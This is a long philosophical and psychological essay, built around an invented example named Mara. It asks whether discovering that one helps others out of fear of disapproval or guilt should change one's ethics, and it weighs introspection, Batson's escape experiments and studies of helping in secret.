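# Discovering self-protective motives behind one's own moral conduct: should it change one's ethics?

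## The discovery and the decisions it forces

People help one another for different reasons, and a helper's own account of those reasons can be wrong. One man sits with a sick friend because he is worried about her, another because he would feel terrible at home or because her sister would hear about it if he stayed away. Philosophers have argued since Plato about whether anyone ever helps for another person's sake, and social psychologists have run experiments on the question since the 1970s. A person who has always believed in their own kindness faces a more personal problem if they come to suspect that it was mostly a way of keeping themselves safe. They have to work out whether the suspicion is correct and, if it is, whether it changes how they ought to live.

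Mara, an invented example, agrees to almost every request. She tells a friend that his unreadable novel is almost ready, and she gives money to anyone who asks, including a cousin who has never paid her back. She has always thought she does this because she cares about people. Then a neighbour asks her for a lift to a hospital appointment, and rings the next day to tell her not to bother. The neighbour still has the appointment and no car, but Mara feels relieved. An hour passes before she wonders how the neighbour will get there. When she thinks back over other favours, she finds that each time she dreaded seeing someone displeased.

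Mara has never written her ethics down, but four principles guide what she does:

1. Keep promises.
2. Help people in serious need.
3. Never refuse a request.
4. Never say what will upset someone.

These are her normative commitments, the principles and values she accepts as guides to what she ought to do. Mara bites her nails out of habit, without thinking that she ought to, but she thinks it would be wrong to turn someone down.

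Real people describe much the same thing. In *Grateful to learn that people pleasing was spiritual bypassing*, Kaspa recalls trying to meet other people's needs before they voiced them, partly from a belief that good people do this and partly to avoid painful feelings. Kaspa concludes that "the kindness was a form of self-protection". This is one person's recollection in a newsletter, but the pattern is common enough that psychologists have tried to measure it. In *Compassion motivations*, Catarino, Gilbert and colleagues developed a questionnaire for what they call submissive compassion, which means helping in order to be liked or valued.

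### What Mara wanted for its own sake

A self-protective motive for helping others is a desire to spare oneself something unpleasant, such as distress, disapproval or guilt. Deciding whether Mara had one requires separating what she wanted for its own sake from what she wanted as a means to something else.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* uses an example to explain the difference between instrumental and ultimate desires. Someone wants an espresso, believes that the best place to get one is the bar on Main Street, and so comes to want to go to Main Street. Her desire to go there is instrumental because she has it as a result of thinking that satisfying it will lead to something else she wants. A chain of such desires must end in an ultimate desire, a desire for something for its own sake, or it would run in a circle or go on for ever. Mara certainly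 wanted to get her neighbour to the hospital, but she may have wanted it only instrumentally, as the coffee drinker wants to go to Main Street.

The psychologists Batson and Shaw give a rule for telling the two apart in *Evidence for Altruism* (1991). On their account, a person stays motivated to pursue a goal until they reach it, and looks for another route if something blocks the way. Someone who reaches an ultimate goal without the means they had planned to use loses interest in the means. So if Mara's ultimate aim had been her neighbour's treatment, the phone call would have brought it no closer, and she should have gone on worrying. If her aim was to avoid the neighbour's displeasure, the phone call achieved it.

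That is decent evidence, though well short of proof. A morning in a hospital car park is a nuisance, and someone who cares a good deal about a neighbour may still be glad to have the morning back. (And Mara did wonder, an hour later.)

Some of the other evidence Mara might consider is weaker. She feels good after helping, but almost anyone feels good after getting what they wanted. As Batson and Shaw point out, the pleasure can follow from reaching a goal without having been the goal. The size of her sacrifices doesn't show that her motives were altruistic either. Batson and Shaw decline to make sacrifice part of the definition of altruism, because someone may hug a friend entirely to comfort them and sacrifice nothing, while a martyr's rewards may grow with the sacrifice. Mara may have done her largest favours where she had the most disapproval to fear.

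Her feelings at the time are a better guide, if she can tell them apart. Empathic concern is a feeling directed at a person in need, such as sympathy or compassion. Batson (2009), in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, stresses that it means feeling *for* someone and need not involve feeling *as* they do, so one can feel it for an unconscious accident victim. Personal distress is one's own upset, alarm or anxiety at another person's suffering or displeasure. When a friend cries in Mara's kitchen, sympathy for the friend is empathic concern, and the panic that makes Mara want the crying to stop is personal distress. Both are usually unpleasant, so she cannot tell them apart by whether they hurt. Each can also lead to the other. Batson observes that people who imagine themselves in someone else's position can get so caught up in their own reactions that they lose sight of the other person.

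### Three self-protective aims

Mara's dread could involve any of three aims, and people who talk about "people-pleasing" tend to lump them together.

One self-protective motive is to end one's own distress at another's suffering. John Aubrey's seventeenth-century life of the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, which the history-of-mathematics site MacTutor reproduces, contains an early example. Hobbes gave sixpence to a poor and infirm old man in the Strand, and a clergyman nearby asked whether he would have done so if Christ had not commanded it. Hobbes said yes, because it pained him to consider the man's condition, and "my alms, giving him some relief, doth also ease me". Aubrey, who was there, thought he saw pity and compassion in Hobbes's eyes, and the "also" in Hobbes's answer leaves open the possibility that he wanted the old man's relief as well as his own.

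Another aim is to avoid other people's anger or disapproval, such as the displeased face in Mara's case. This aim can motivate her only when someone knows what she did or might find out. She has nothing to fear from a neighbour who will never learn that she could have helped.

The remaining aim is to avoid guilt, a punishment people inflict on themselves. Mara gives to a street collector she will never see again, with nobody watching, because otherwise she would feel guilty all evening. Guilt makes it harder to call all such conduct selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) raises the possibility that guilt presupposes a desire to do what one believes is right, which is not a desire about oneself. If so, a person who helps to escape guilt is protecting herself from a feeling she could have only if she also cared about acting rightly.

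Any of these aims, or plain concern for her neighbour, could have led Mara to drive on the day of the appointment. Batson and Shaw compare trying to infer a goal from a single act to solving one equation with two unknowns. The aims differ only in what else, besides Mara's own help, would have satisfied them.

| Mara's aim | What would satisfy it without her helping | Does the help have to work? |
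|---|---|---|
| End her own distress | Someone else helps, or she gets away from the sight of the need | Yes, while she remains exposed to the need |
| Avoid others' disapproval | Someone else helps, or she has an excuse that others accept, or nobody finds out | Often not: a visible effort may do |
| Avoid guilt | Someone else helps, or she has an excuse that she believes herself | Often not: having tried may do |
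| Benefit the neighbour | Someone else helps, and helps effectively | Yes |

Batson and Shaw group censure and guilt as punishments that a person can escape in the same ways. The table lists them in separate rows because an excuse that satisfies the neighbour may not satisfy Mara.

A person can have more than one of these aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* gives the example of a driver who slows down near playing children because she cares about them and also because she does not want a conviction for reckless driving. One motive is altruistic and the other self-interested, and her act comes from both. Batson and Shaw add that when such motives favor the same act, their strengths should sum. So Mara may find that she acted mostly from fear, but it would take much more evidence to show that fear was her only motive.

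Some of Mara's promise-keeping may also come from neither concern nor fear. A person who returns a borrowed book on the agreed day simply because they gave their word has a different motive, which is also moral. Mara therefore shouldn't assume that she acted from fear whenever she didn't act from concern.

### Motives, commitments and other people

Suppose the discovery is at least largely true. It concerns Mara's motives, which she can change without changing her beliefs about what she ought to do. She might keep her commitment to help people in serious need and come to act on it out of concern for them. She might also change a principle while the old motive remains. For example, she could decide that "never refuse a request" is a bad principle and drop it, but still feel sick with dread each time she says no.

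One reason to keep the two apart is that the quality of a motive does not determine whether an act was justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on altruism notes that someone may sincerely try to benefit another person, misjudge what would help, and do something they ought not to have done. Poor motives don't settle the matter either. If Mara had driven her neighbour to the hospital purely out of fear, the neighbour would still have seen the doctor.

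Mara's discovery gives very little support to psychological egoism, the claim that all ultimate desires are self-interested, though she may also be tempted to infer from her own case that everyone is protecting themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on egoism describes a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others. An egoist can reply that the soldier acted to avoid years of guilt. Perhaps some soldiers would, but a self-interested explanation that fits them, or Mara, gives no reason to think that one fits every case.

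Pointing to childhood does not help the egoist either. Perhaps children first help because it brings them approval, and only later come to want other people's welfare for its own sake. According to the same entry, such desires could begin this way without being self-interested, since where a desire came from does not determine what it is a desire for. A more modest view, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka called predominant egoism, is that people do act unselfishly, but rarely, and mostly when the sacrifice is small and the gain to others large, or when friends, family or favourite causes benefit. Mara could believe that and still think she might care about her neighbour.

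Her discovery troubles her because she thinks kindness can be free of self-interest and that hers fell short of this. If psychological egoism were true, all ultimate desires would be self-interested and no such kindness would be possible. Her discovery would then hardly be worth having, because she would have learned only which of her own interests she had been serving.

Ethical egoism is a separate claim that each person ought to do what is best for themselves. Because it concerns what people should do, a description of what has motivated Mara so far does not establish it. People use moral principles partly to criticise their own motives, so finding a self-protective motive does not mean she should keep protecting herself.

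### The order of the decisions

Mara has five things to decide, and taking them in order helps because a mistake about an early one carries over to the rest.

She has to decide whether the discovery is true. Batson and Shaw allow that people can believe they are acting altruistically when they are acting egoistically, and the reverse. Someone who has just caught herself feeling relieved about a neighbour's phone call is inclined to over-correct. If she has misread the relief, she may have little else to decide.

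If the discovery holds up, Mara has to decide what it means for the moral worth of her past acts. Moral worth is the credit an agent deserves for a right act, and it depends on why they did it. Kant held that conduct has true moral worth only when a person acts "not from inclination but from duty". Whatever Mara concludes, she will not yet know whether her principles are correct. The two questions are easy to confuse because shame about one's past can feel much like doubt about one's principles.

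Mara may suspect that her belief that one should never refuse a request comes only from growing up in a home where refusals led to shouting. If she concludes that the belief is therefore unjustified, she has made a debunking argument, which holds that a belief is unjustified because of what caused it. She has to decide which of the four commitments, if any, such an argument undermines.

Then she has to decide which commitments to change. Objections other than a debunking argument could also count against one of them. "Never refuse a request" might be a bad principle wherever she got it from, for instance because living by it is servile. Servility is a habit of treating one's own rights or interests as counting for less than other people's. It is not obvious that this is a moral failing. Hill notes in *Servility and self-respect* (2012) that submissive people seem morally defective in some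 way, yet if they sacrifice only their own interests, nobody else seems to have a right to complain. In *Self-respect reconsidered* (2012), Hill restates an earlier proposal that such people may fail to appreciate their equal basic rights, because they are unaware of their standing as equals or undervalue it. Mara could be servile in this sense even if she did every favour out of love.

Last, she has to decide whether to try to weaken the dread, cultivate concern alongside it, or leave it alone where it does no harm. This decision comes after those about her commitments because the dread currently motivates much of her conduct, some of it worth keeping. If she got rid of the dread first, she might stop giving lifts to the hospital before working out whether she ought to give them.

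## Checking the discovery: what introspection can show about motives

Mara's evidence so far comes from introspection. She feels relief after helping people. When she thinks back over old favours, she remembers dreading each one. She also remembers that refusals led to shouting in her childhood home, and supposes that she learned there to say yes. She concludes that she helps for the sake of the relief, that fear has always been her only motive, and that she is still trying to stop her father from shouting. Any of these conclusions could be true, but none of them follows from what she has noticed.

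### Relief as a result and relief as a goal

Suppose Mara drives a friend to the airport. The friend catches her plane, and Mara feels happier all the way home. Unlike her relief at the cancelled lift, this feeling comes from things going well for someone else, and she wonders whether she drove her friend in order to feel it.

The English bishop Joseph Butler, in *Fifteen Sermons* (1726), gave a reason for doubting it. A hungry person enjoys eating food but not swallowing a stone, because she has an appetite only for food. Her pleasure depends on an appetite she already had, so Butler concluded that the appetite was for the food itself, not for the pleasure of eating it. Similarly, Mara would feel nothing when the plane took off with her friend on board unless she had already wanted something that her friend's departure gave her.

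Butler also warned against calling every desire selfish just because the desire, and the pleasure of satisfying it, belong to the person who has it. By that standard, a man who ruins himself for a friend, or for revenge, would be acting from self-love, and we would need new words to distinguish him from someone who coolly works out his own advantage.

Hume, in *Of Self-love*, the second appendix to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, made much the same argument with more examples. Hunger aims at eating, but eating is pleasant, so a person may then also want the pleasure. The desire for fame also comes before the pleasure of it, since someone with no vanity takes no delight in praise. Hume saw no reason why kindness should be different. We want another person's good, we enjoy it when it comes, and afterwards we pursue it "from the combined motives of benevolence and self-enjoyment".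 So Mara may look forward to the drive home and still want her friend to catch the plane.

One of Hume's examples should worry Mara, though. If the desire for praise can be as basic as hunger, then perhaps she first wanted her friend not to be cross with her. Her relief would still depend on an earlier desire, as Butler said, but that desire would be about her friend's opinion of her. Butler's argument gives Mara a reason to think that she wanted something besides relief, but not a way to find out what it was.

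The argument also has a gap, which the philosopher Elliott Sober pointed out and Tilley (2018) examines at length in *Butler's Stone*. Butler's premise is that the pleasure comes after the desire and because of it. An egoist can accept this and say that the *expectation* of pleasure came before the desire. Mara knows from experience that doing favours leaves her calm. Because she expects the calm, she forms a desire to drive her friend to the airport. She then feels calm only because she has satisfied that desire, but she formed the desire in order to feel calm.

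Lord Kames, an eighteenth-century Scottish judge, argued that nobody can look forward to the satisfaction of a kind deed until they want to do it, so the desire has to come before the expectation. Tilley replies that people often expect to enjoy things they don't yet want, because someone they trust recommends them or because they resemble things they have enjoyed before. People can also enjoy some things, like a cool breeze, without having wanted them first.

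Tilley still finds Butler's premise useful for answering an argument he often meets, that because satisfying a desire normally brings pleasure, the best explanation is that people wanted the pleasure all along. If some pleasures come because a person has satisfied a desire, then the satisfied desire already explains the pleasure, whether or not the desire began in self-interest. Mara's relief on the way home is therefore no reason to prefer the selfish account of why she drove.

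It is no reason to reject that account either. Some people do help for the relief, and nothing in Butler or Hume shows that Mara isn't one of them. LaFollette (1988), in *The Truth in Psychological Egoism*, compares two people who each cook a special meal for a husband. One wants him to be happy and is pleased when he is, while the other uses the meal to get her own satisfaction. Both enjoy the evening. LaFollette asks what sense we could make of someone who regularly did things the love of her life would appreciate and felt miserable every time. A loving cook should enjoy the evening too, so enjoyment doesn't show that a cook is selfish.

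Mara can catch this mistake by asking whether she would have expected the same good feeling if she had cared about the other person. If so, she should not count it as evidence. That rules out her lightness after the airport. She can still count her relief at the cancelled lift, since someone who cared about the neighbour would have had at least a mixed reaction to the cancellation.

### Finding fear without finding only fear

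When Mara looks back at the airport trip, she finds dread and stops looking. LaFollette describes this mistake in his general discussion of egoism. People who say that everyone acts from self-interest may mean that it is always *a* motive, or that it is always the *only* one. He thinks the first claim might be true, but it would not be egoism as philosophers have understood it. A person whose only motive was self-interest would always take the option she thought best for herself, even if it was only slightly better, whereas someone who also had other motives would sometimes give up the slight advantage.

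So Mara might remember that she could have paid for a taxi. Her friend would have thanked her just as warmly, and Mara would have had the morning free. She drove because her friend is frightened of flying and hates waiting alone. That memory doesn't rule out dread as a motive, but her choice to drive is hard to explain by dread alone.

Hume noticed the opposite error. He wrote that our main motive is often hidden from us when it is mixed with others that, out of vanity, we would like to think stronger. Kant went further and doubted that anyone could be sure of having acted without some hidden self-love. Hume's example is a man who has lost someone who was both his friend and his patron, and who flatters himself that his grief is all affection. The man overlooks his self-interest, but he may well have loved his friend. Mara has noticed her own self-interest and is now in danger of overlooking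 the affection that came with it.

Hume also limited which hidden motives we should suspect. People conceal motives from themselves out of vanity, but he knew of no case where a motive stayed hidden because it was too intricate to notice. Fear of seeing someone displeased is simple enough to be a plausible hidden motive, since even a child can have it. If Mara came to believe that she sat with a dying aunt to create a memory that would later protect her from doubting her own kindness, Hume would find that motive too intricate to be plausible, like explaining a loaded wagon's movement by the wheels and springs of a watch.

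Mara should be wary of explanations of that kind because they are always available. Brunero (2002), in *Evolution, Altruism and "Internal Reward" Explanations*, discusses the view of Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson that one can always explain apparent altruism by some psychological benefit to the helper. Mara can always explain her own conduct this way. If she gave money when nobody was watching, she can say she was avoiding guilt. If she remembers no guilt, she can say she acted early enough to prevent it. Piper, in *The Problem of Moral Motivation*, objects that this begs the question, because it turns a claim about how people happen to be into one that no fact could count against. Piper argues that unless something settles whether a hidden desire moved the person, the word "desire" has become too broad to distinguish anything.

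Mara can remedy this by writing down, before she examines a particular favour, what she would accept as a sign that she had some motive besides fear. It might be a memory of worrying about the person after the favour was over, when nobody could blame her for anything. If she can't think of any such sign, she is applying a theory to her motives instead of investigating them.

### What fear taught and what it still does

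The shouting in Mara's childhood feels more like an explanation than the rest of her evidence. It may well explain how she came to be helpful, but it doesn't show what she wants now, just as knowing that children first helped to win approval doesn't show why they help later.

Piccinini and Schulz (2018), in *The Ways of Altruism*, classify motives for helping by what the desire is for and how it arose. They call a desire egoistically produced if it comes from a mechanism that evolved only because it raised its owner's reproductive success. Their main example is learning from rewards and punishments, which even sea slugs can do. Such learning can strengthen an ultimate desire for someone else's good by rewarding a creature for having that desire or punishing it for lacking it. They call this combination nonclassical altruism, to distinguish it from classical altruism, in which the desire has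 no egoistic source.

Piccinini and Schulz use soldiers as an example. Training, discipline and combat reward soldiers who look after one another and punish those who don't, and many soldiers come to care about their comrades for the comrades' own sake. They say that what these soldiers want for each other is comparable to what family members want for each other, although it has a different origin. A soldier who learned to care because his sergeant punished him for not caring doesn't have to be thinking about the sergeant when he pulls a friend out of a burning vehicle.

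Garson (2016) draws a related distinction in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*. On one view, people ultimately desire only their own pleasure and the absence of pain. On the other, they can ultimately desire other things too, but pleasure and pain determine which desires grow stronger. The second view could be true of Mara without the first. Fear of shouting may have strengthened her wish for other people to be all right, and she may now want this for their sake.

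But it may not have. The shouting in Mara's home followed refusals, so what it taught her most directly was to comply. Piccinini and Schulz say that reward-based learning mainly reinforces altruistic desires that already exist, and that something else has to produce them first. For Mara to have become a nonclassical altruist, then, she must have had some concern for others that the learning could work on. That is plausible enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on altruism describes experiments in which children of about eighteen months crossed a room, unasked, to pick up a clothespin that an adult had dropped. (Someone may have rewarded those children for helping before, as the entry points out.)

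Piccinini and Schulz also mention, in a footnote, a creature that responds to punishment by working out how to avoid it, and they class this creature as an egoist. A six-year-old who thinks "if I offer to wash up, he won't start" is reasoning this way, and an adult can go on doing it with her colleagues. So the same childhood could have left Mara with real concern for people, a well-practised method of keeping them calm, or some of both.

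She may also have neither when she says yes. The same encyclopedia entry reports a proposal by Gęsiarz and Crockett that a habitual system produces some helping. If an action has been rewarded often enough, the person repeats it even when there is no reward to expect. When Mara answers "of course" before her colleague has finished the sentence, there may be no desire behind her answer worth analysing.

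So she needs evidence about the present. She can ask herself what would happen if she said no to a colleague who has never raised his voice, and notice whether she tenses when she imagines it. If she feels the old alarm, she has some reason to think that fear still influences her. If she has only the story about her father, she knows something about her childhood but not much yet about why she acted as she did last Tuesday. Piccinini and Schulz's argument is largely evolutionary, and they say that it is not conclusive. But their account only has to be possible to show that the inference from origin to motive fails.

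### How well people know why they acted

Mara can probably tell that she was afraid, but it is harder for her to know whether the fear made her help. She may protest that she isn't inferring her motive and is directly aware of it, but psychologists have collected evidence that people can be wrong about why they acted.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the best-known collection of evidence, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) concluded that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes that lead from a stimulus to a response. People sometimes do not notice what influenced them, or do not notice their own response. They may also notice both and fail to realise that one affected the other. Only this last failure is relevant to Mara, because she knows that someone asked her for a favour, that she was anxious and that she agreed.

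*What We Don't Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*, an article on a psychology website, describes one of the studies, which was conducted among shoppers. Researchers pretending to run a consumer survey asked passers-by to evaluate four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by about four to one, but when the researchers asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position. Any shopper who said that the pair on the right was better made was wrong.

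In another experiment, by Nisbett and Schachter in 1966, some participants took a dummy pill before receiving electric shocks. The experimenters told them the pill would cause palpitations and trembling, much as a shock does. The essay *the limits of introspection*, on the forum LessWrong, reports that those who took the pill tolerated shocks four times as strong as the others did. Only three of twelve made any connection between the pill and how much shock they had tolerated.

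A reader of that essay asked whether the few who noticed the influence could have produced the whole difference between the groups. If so, the experiment would be no evidence that people are unaware of what moves them. With these figures, those few seem unlikely to account for all of it. If the fourfold difference is between averages, and the nine who made no connection tolerated no more than the comparison group, the other three would have had to tolerate about thirteen times as much. But twelve people is a very small number, and the question applies to every study of this type.

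Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) wrote in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, yet no experimental programme was continuing its work. Their own research provided such a programme. They asked volunteers to choose between photographs of faces, sometimes swapped the photographs by sleight of hand, and then asked the volunteers why they had chosen a face they had in fact rejected. Many explained the choice without noticing the swap, an effect the researchers called choice blindness. In 2012 Hall and colleagues secretly reversed some of the moral opinions that people had just marked on a questionnaire, and many participants went on to defend the opposite of what they had said.

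These experiments show that people can give sincere, fluent reasons that cannot be the real ones, but not that people always do so. There is respectable evidence that they don't. Critics of Nisbett and Wilson complained that several of the supporting studies used the wrong statistical tests. They reanalysed one of these studies, by Nisbett and Bellows, and found clear evidence that its participants had access to their own mental processes. They suggested that psychologists ask under what conditions people have such access, rather than whether they have it.

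More recently, Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn combined seventeen exact replications of a study in which people predicted their own results on Implicit Association Tests. These computer tests use reaction times to measure how readily someone associates a social group with good or bad things, and many psychologists had thought that they measured unconscious attitudes. People predicted their pattern of results across five pairs of groups fairly well, with a corrected average correlation of 0.56, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect match. In the online studies the figure was only 0.37. The original author ran or closely supervised all seventeen replications, so one from an unconnected laboratory would be useful. The findings also concern attitudes to groups, not motives for favours. Still, they are strong evidence that looking inward can reveal something.

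Mara should probably trust her memory that she was anxious more than her judgement that the anxiety made her act. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that when people cannot observe the causes of what they did, they fall back on a theory about what would plausibly have caused it. Last year Mara believed she was a kind person and found kindness whenever she looked inward, and now that she believes she is a frightened one, she finds fear.

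### The pull of the selfish explanation

If people fill the gaps with theories, it matters which theories they already know, and many know egoism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on altruism, egoism was arguably the dominant view of human motivation in the social sciences for much of the twentieth century. LaFollette reports that people outside philosophy also widely believe it. He suggests that this is because most of us have at some point caught ourselves being less generous than we thought, and it is easy to conclude that we would always find the same thing if we looked hard enough.

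The psychologist Dale Miller argues that self-interest is a social norm as well as a theory. People believe that others act from self-interest and expect the same of them, so they give selfish reasons for their actions even when they had better ones. Similarly, Holmes, Miller and Lerner found in 2002 that people were more willing to give to a charity when it offered them a small product in return. The researchers suggested that the product let people act on their compassion while appearing, perhaps even to themselves, to be making a purchase.

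That is evidence about how people prefer their giving to look. It does not by itself show that they misremember their own motives as selfish. Mara's case also differs because being afraid of one's neighbour is not respectable, so she is not boasting of her hard-headedness. But she may find the harsher explanation more believable because it is harsher. A person who has just discovered that she flattered herself for years is likely to distrust any explanation that makes her look good.

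People also misjudge their own motives in flattering ways. For example, they tend to believe they care less about status than other people do. So a motive isn't credible just because Mara seems to find it in herself, whether it is kind or ugly.

### How much a report of fear should count

Suppose that before Mara examines her feelings, she thinks there is a 40% chance that fear is her main motive for helping. Suppose also that people whose main motive is fear find fear 80% of the time when they look inward, and that other people find it 50% of the time, either because fear was a lesser motive or because they are in a mood to think badly of themselves.

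Now take a hundred people in Mara's position. Fear is the main motive for 40 of them, and 32 of those report it. It is not the main motive for the other 60, but 30 of those report it too. That makes 62 people who report fear, of whom 32 are right, or about 52%. In symbols:

(0.4 × 0.8) ÷ (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.32 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 0.52

So what felt to Mara like a revelation should move her from 40% to a little over 50%. The three inputs are invented, and no experiment has measured them for people like her, but the calculation can show how the answer depends on them.

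| What Mara assumes | Chance that fear is her main motive, once she reports fear |
|---|---|
| The figures above | 52% |
| Only 20% of people mainly moved by something else report fear | 73% |
| 70% of people mainly moved by something else report fear | 43% |
| A starting estimate of 20% | 29% |
| A starting estimate of 60% | 71% |

The value of Mara's report depends heavily on the rate of false reports. If the work on overstated self-interest applies to her, that rate is high and her report is weak evidence. If the rate reached 80%, the same as the rate of true reports, she would learn nothing from introspection. She could lower it by asking herself a better question. Many people who helped mainly out of concern will answer yes to "Was I afraid?", but fewer should answer yes to "Did I stop thinking about her once I knew that she wasn't angry?"

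On the original figures, she would have learned more from finding no fear than she did from finding it. Of the 40 people whose main motive was fear, 8 report none, as do 30 of the other 60, so the chance that fear was the main motive would have fallen from 40% to about 21%.

Mara looked at more than one favour and found dread every time, but her reports are far from independent. She went through all those favours in the same shaken mood and with the same new theory about herself, so whatever distorted her memory of one could have distorted the rest. Five independent reports would raise the probability from 40% to about 87%, but hers support a smaller increase. She would do better to look again in a month, or to ask what the friend she drove to the airport remembers. Better still, she could find out what she does when someone needs help and she has an easy way to avoid giving it.

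## Tests that separate fear from concern

Someone who helps others to protect herself should stop helping once she has an easier way to protect herself. Psychologists and economists have built many experiments on this idea, in which they offer people a way out that does nothing for the person in need and count how many take it. Some let people leave, while others let them refuse in secret or pay to avoid the request. Mara can look for similar ways out in her own life.

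### Leaving the need behind

In 1981 Batson and colleagues tested whether people help in order to escape a distressing sight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on empirical approaches to altruism, each student watched what she thought was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, doing a task while receiving electric shocks at random intervals. The broadcast was a recording, and Elaine was working with the experimenters. Elaine looked very uncomfortable during the shocks. After two trials she explained that a childhood trauma had left her unusually sensitive to them, and an assistant suggested that the student watching might take her place.

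The experimenters told some students that if they refused they would have to watch eight more trials, and told the others that they could go. They also showed every student a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in. For half of the students the answers were very like their own, and for the other half they were very different. People tend to feel more for someone they think resembles them, so the experimenters used the questionnaire to raise or lower empathic concern. There were 44 students, all women, with 11 in each group. These are the shares who agreed to take the shocks:

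| | Free to leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed very different | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed similar | 91% | 82% |

When Elaine seemed different, seven of the eleven students who had to keep watching took her place, but only two of the eleven who could leave did so. The experimenters assigned students to these groups at random, so it is reasonable to think that about five of the seven helped because they couldn't get away. When Elaine seemed similar, ten out of eleven took the shocks even though they could have walked out. (The gap between 91% and 82% is one student.)

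Batson's group ran six experiments like this and saw the same pattern in all but one. In the exception, they told students that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful", and even students who felt a good deal of empathy helped less if they could leave. A person can care about someone and still leave when helping demands too much. Mara should therefore try the test on small favours, such as lending a colleague her stapler, because her unwillingness to make a large sacrifice for him isn't evidence of why she does them.

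A more serious objection is that people can leave a distressing scene and still be troubled by it. Students who liked Elaine may have expected to go on thinking about her on the bus home. If so, leaving would not have ended their distress, and even a completely self-protective student would have had a reason to take the shocks. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of leaving your own mother in grave distress. Hardly anyone could do that and expect to be untroubled afterwards, so people who stay with their mothers might be doing it for their own peace of mind.

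Stocks, Lishner and Decker (2009), in *Altruism or psychological escape*, answered this with two experiments that varied how easily people expected to stop thinking about the victim. People who felt strong empathy helped more than others even when they expected to stop easily. That counts against the bus-ride explanation, at least in situations like the ones Batson studied. But the first experiment also gave signs that wanting to escape the thought of someone's suffering is a separate motive that sometimes leads people to help. This second result matters as much as the first to Mara, who isn't trying to settle the general debate about altruism. Both motives seem to exist, and she wants to know how much of each she has.

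Mara can apply the escape test by looking for times when a need continued after she no longer had to see it. Suppose she brought lunch every day for a fortnight to a colleague whose husband was ill, but stopped when the colleague moved to another floor. The students who thought Elaine was nothing like them behaved the same way. If Mara had kept taking lunch upstairs, it would have counted in her favour, though less so if she had been lying awake over the colleague and wanted to sleep. The strongest evidence would be a case where she had forgotten the matter altogether, a reminder appeared on her phone, and she rang the colleague even though she could have swiped it away with only a few seconds' discomfort.

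### Refusing when nobody will know

Mara mostly dreads other people's displeasure, and she can escape that without going anywhere if nobody finds out that she refused. Archer, Diaz-Loving and colleagues (1981), in *The Role of Dispositional Empathy and Social Evaluation*, argued that an explanation of how empathy leads to helping should include the prospect of other people's judgement. One can turn this into an unflattering theory. People learn that others blame them more for refusing someone pitiable, so they take a pang of sympathy as a warning that they will be blamed if they refuse. On this theory, they help more when they feel more sympathy, but they do so to protect their reputations.

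Fultz and colleagues (1986) tested the theory by letting students refuse to help in secret. In the first study nobody, including the person in need, would know that a student had refused. Students who reported more empathy still offered more help. In the second study students read notes from Janet Arnold, a lonely first-year student far from home who hoped to find a friend. The experimenters told half of them to imagine how she felt, and the other half to stay objective and concentrate on her communication techniques. The students then received an unexpected invitation to join a study of long-term relationships, which would mean spending time with Janet.

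For some students, the experimenters arranged for a refusal to stay secret. The notes came in a sealed envelope that only the student would open, and her reply went back in another. Janet would hear about the invitation only if the student accepted it. The other students knew that the experimenter would read everything and that Janet would learn of a refusal. In both conditions, students who had imagined Janet's feelings offered more time than those who had not, as one would expect if they wanted Janet to be less lonely.

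But only 22 students took part in the first study and 32 in the second. The second study had four groups of about eight people each, so it could have detected only a very large effect of secrecy.

McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough (2024), in *Does empathy promote helping by activating altruistic motivation*, repeated the Janet study in a preregistered experiment with 280 undergraduates. This time neither the instruction to imagine the other person's feelings nor the secrecy significantly changed how much time students offered. Each extra point of reported empathic concern went with about a third more hours offered, while reported personal distress made no detectable difference.

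McCauley and colleagues called this result "a partially successful replication", although their preprint had said that the findings "sit uneasily" with the original ones. The main problem seems to be that telling people to imagine someone's feelings has little effect. In the replication, it raised reported concern by only about a third of a point. If a whole point goes with a third more hours, a third of a point should go with roughly a tenth more, and 280 students are too few to detect that reliably. The link between reported concern and helping is better supported. The encyclopedia entry cites a study of 680 online participants by McAuliffe and colleagues that also found it. But this link is weaker evidence than a successful manipulation would have been, because people who like to think of themselves as warm might both report concern and volunteer for that reason.

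Secrecy could have no effect on average and still have a large effect on some people, so someone like Mara could have been among the 280 participants and behaved quite differently from the average. McCauley and colleagues asked students how much they wanted their moral character to show in public, and concluded that those who wanted this more were helping partly to avoid disapproval. They also concluded that students who endorsed a principle of caring for people in need were acting from real concern, but this finding is shakier because they had found no evidence for it in the preprint.

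The newest experiment on secrecy suggests the opposite. Yamamoto and Hashimoto (2026), in *Empathic Concern and Altruistic Allocation Under Loss Framing*, gave Japanese undergraduates 500 yen each to divide with a stranger as they liked. Economists call this a dictator game, because the stranger has no say. Some students learned that the stranger had also had 500 yen but had just lost 400 of it in a lottery, and others that the stranger had lost nothing. Some believed the stranger would find out the amount and the room number it came from. The rest believed the stranger would never know there had been anything to divide.

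Students gave an average of 318 yen to a stranger who had lost money and 192 yen to one who hadn't, when the stranger would find out about the gift. When the stranger wouldn't find out, they gave 210 and 229 yen, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So bad luck increased giving only when the recipient would know about it, as the unflattering theory predicts.

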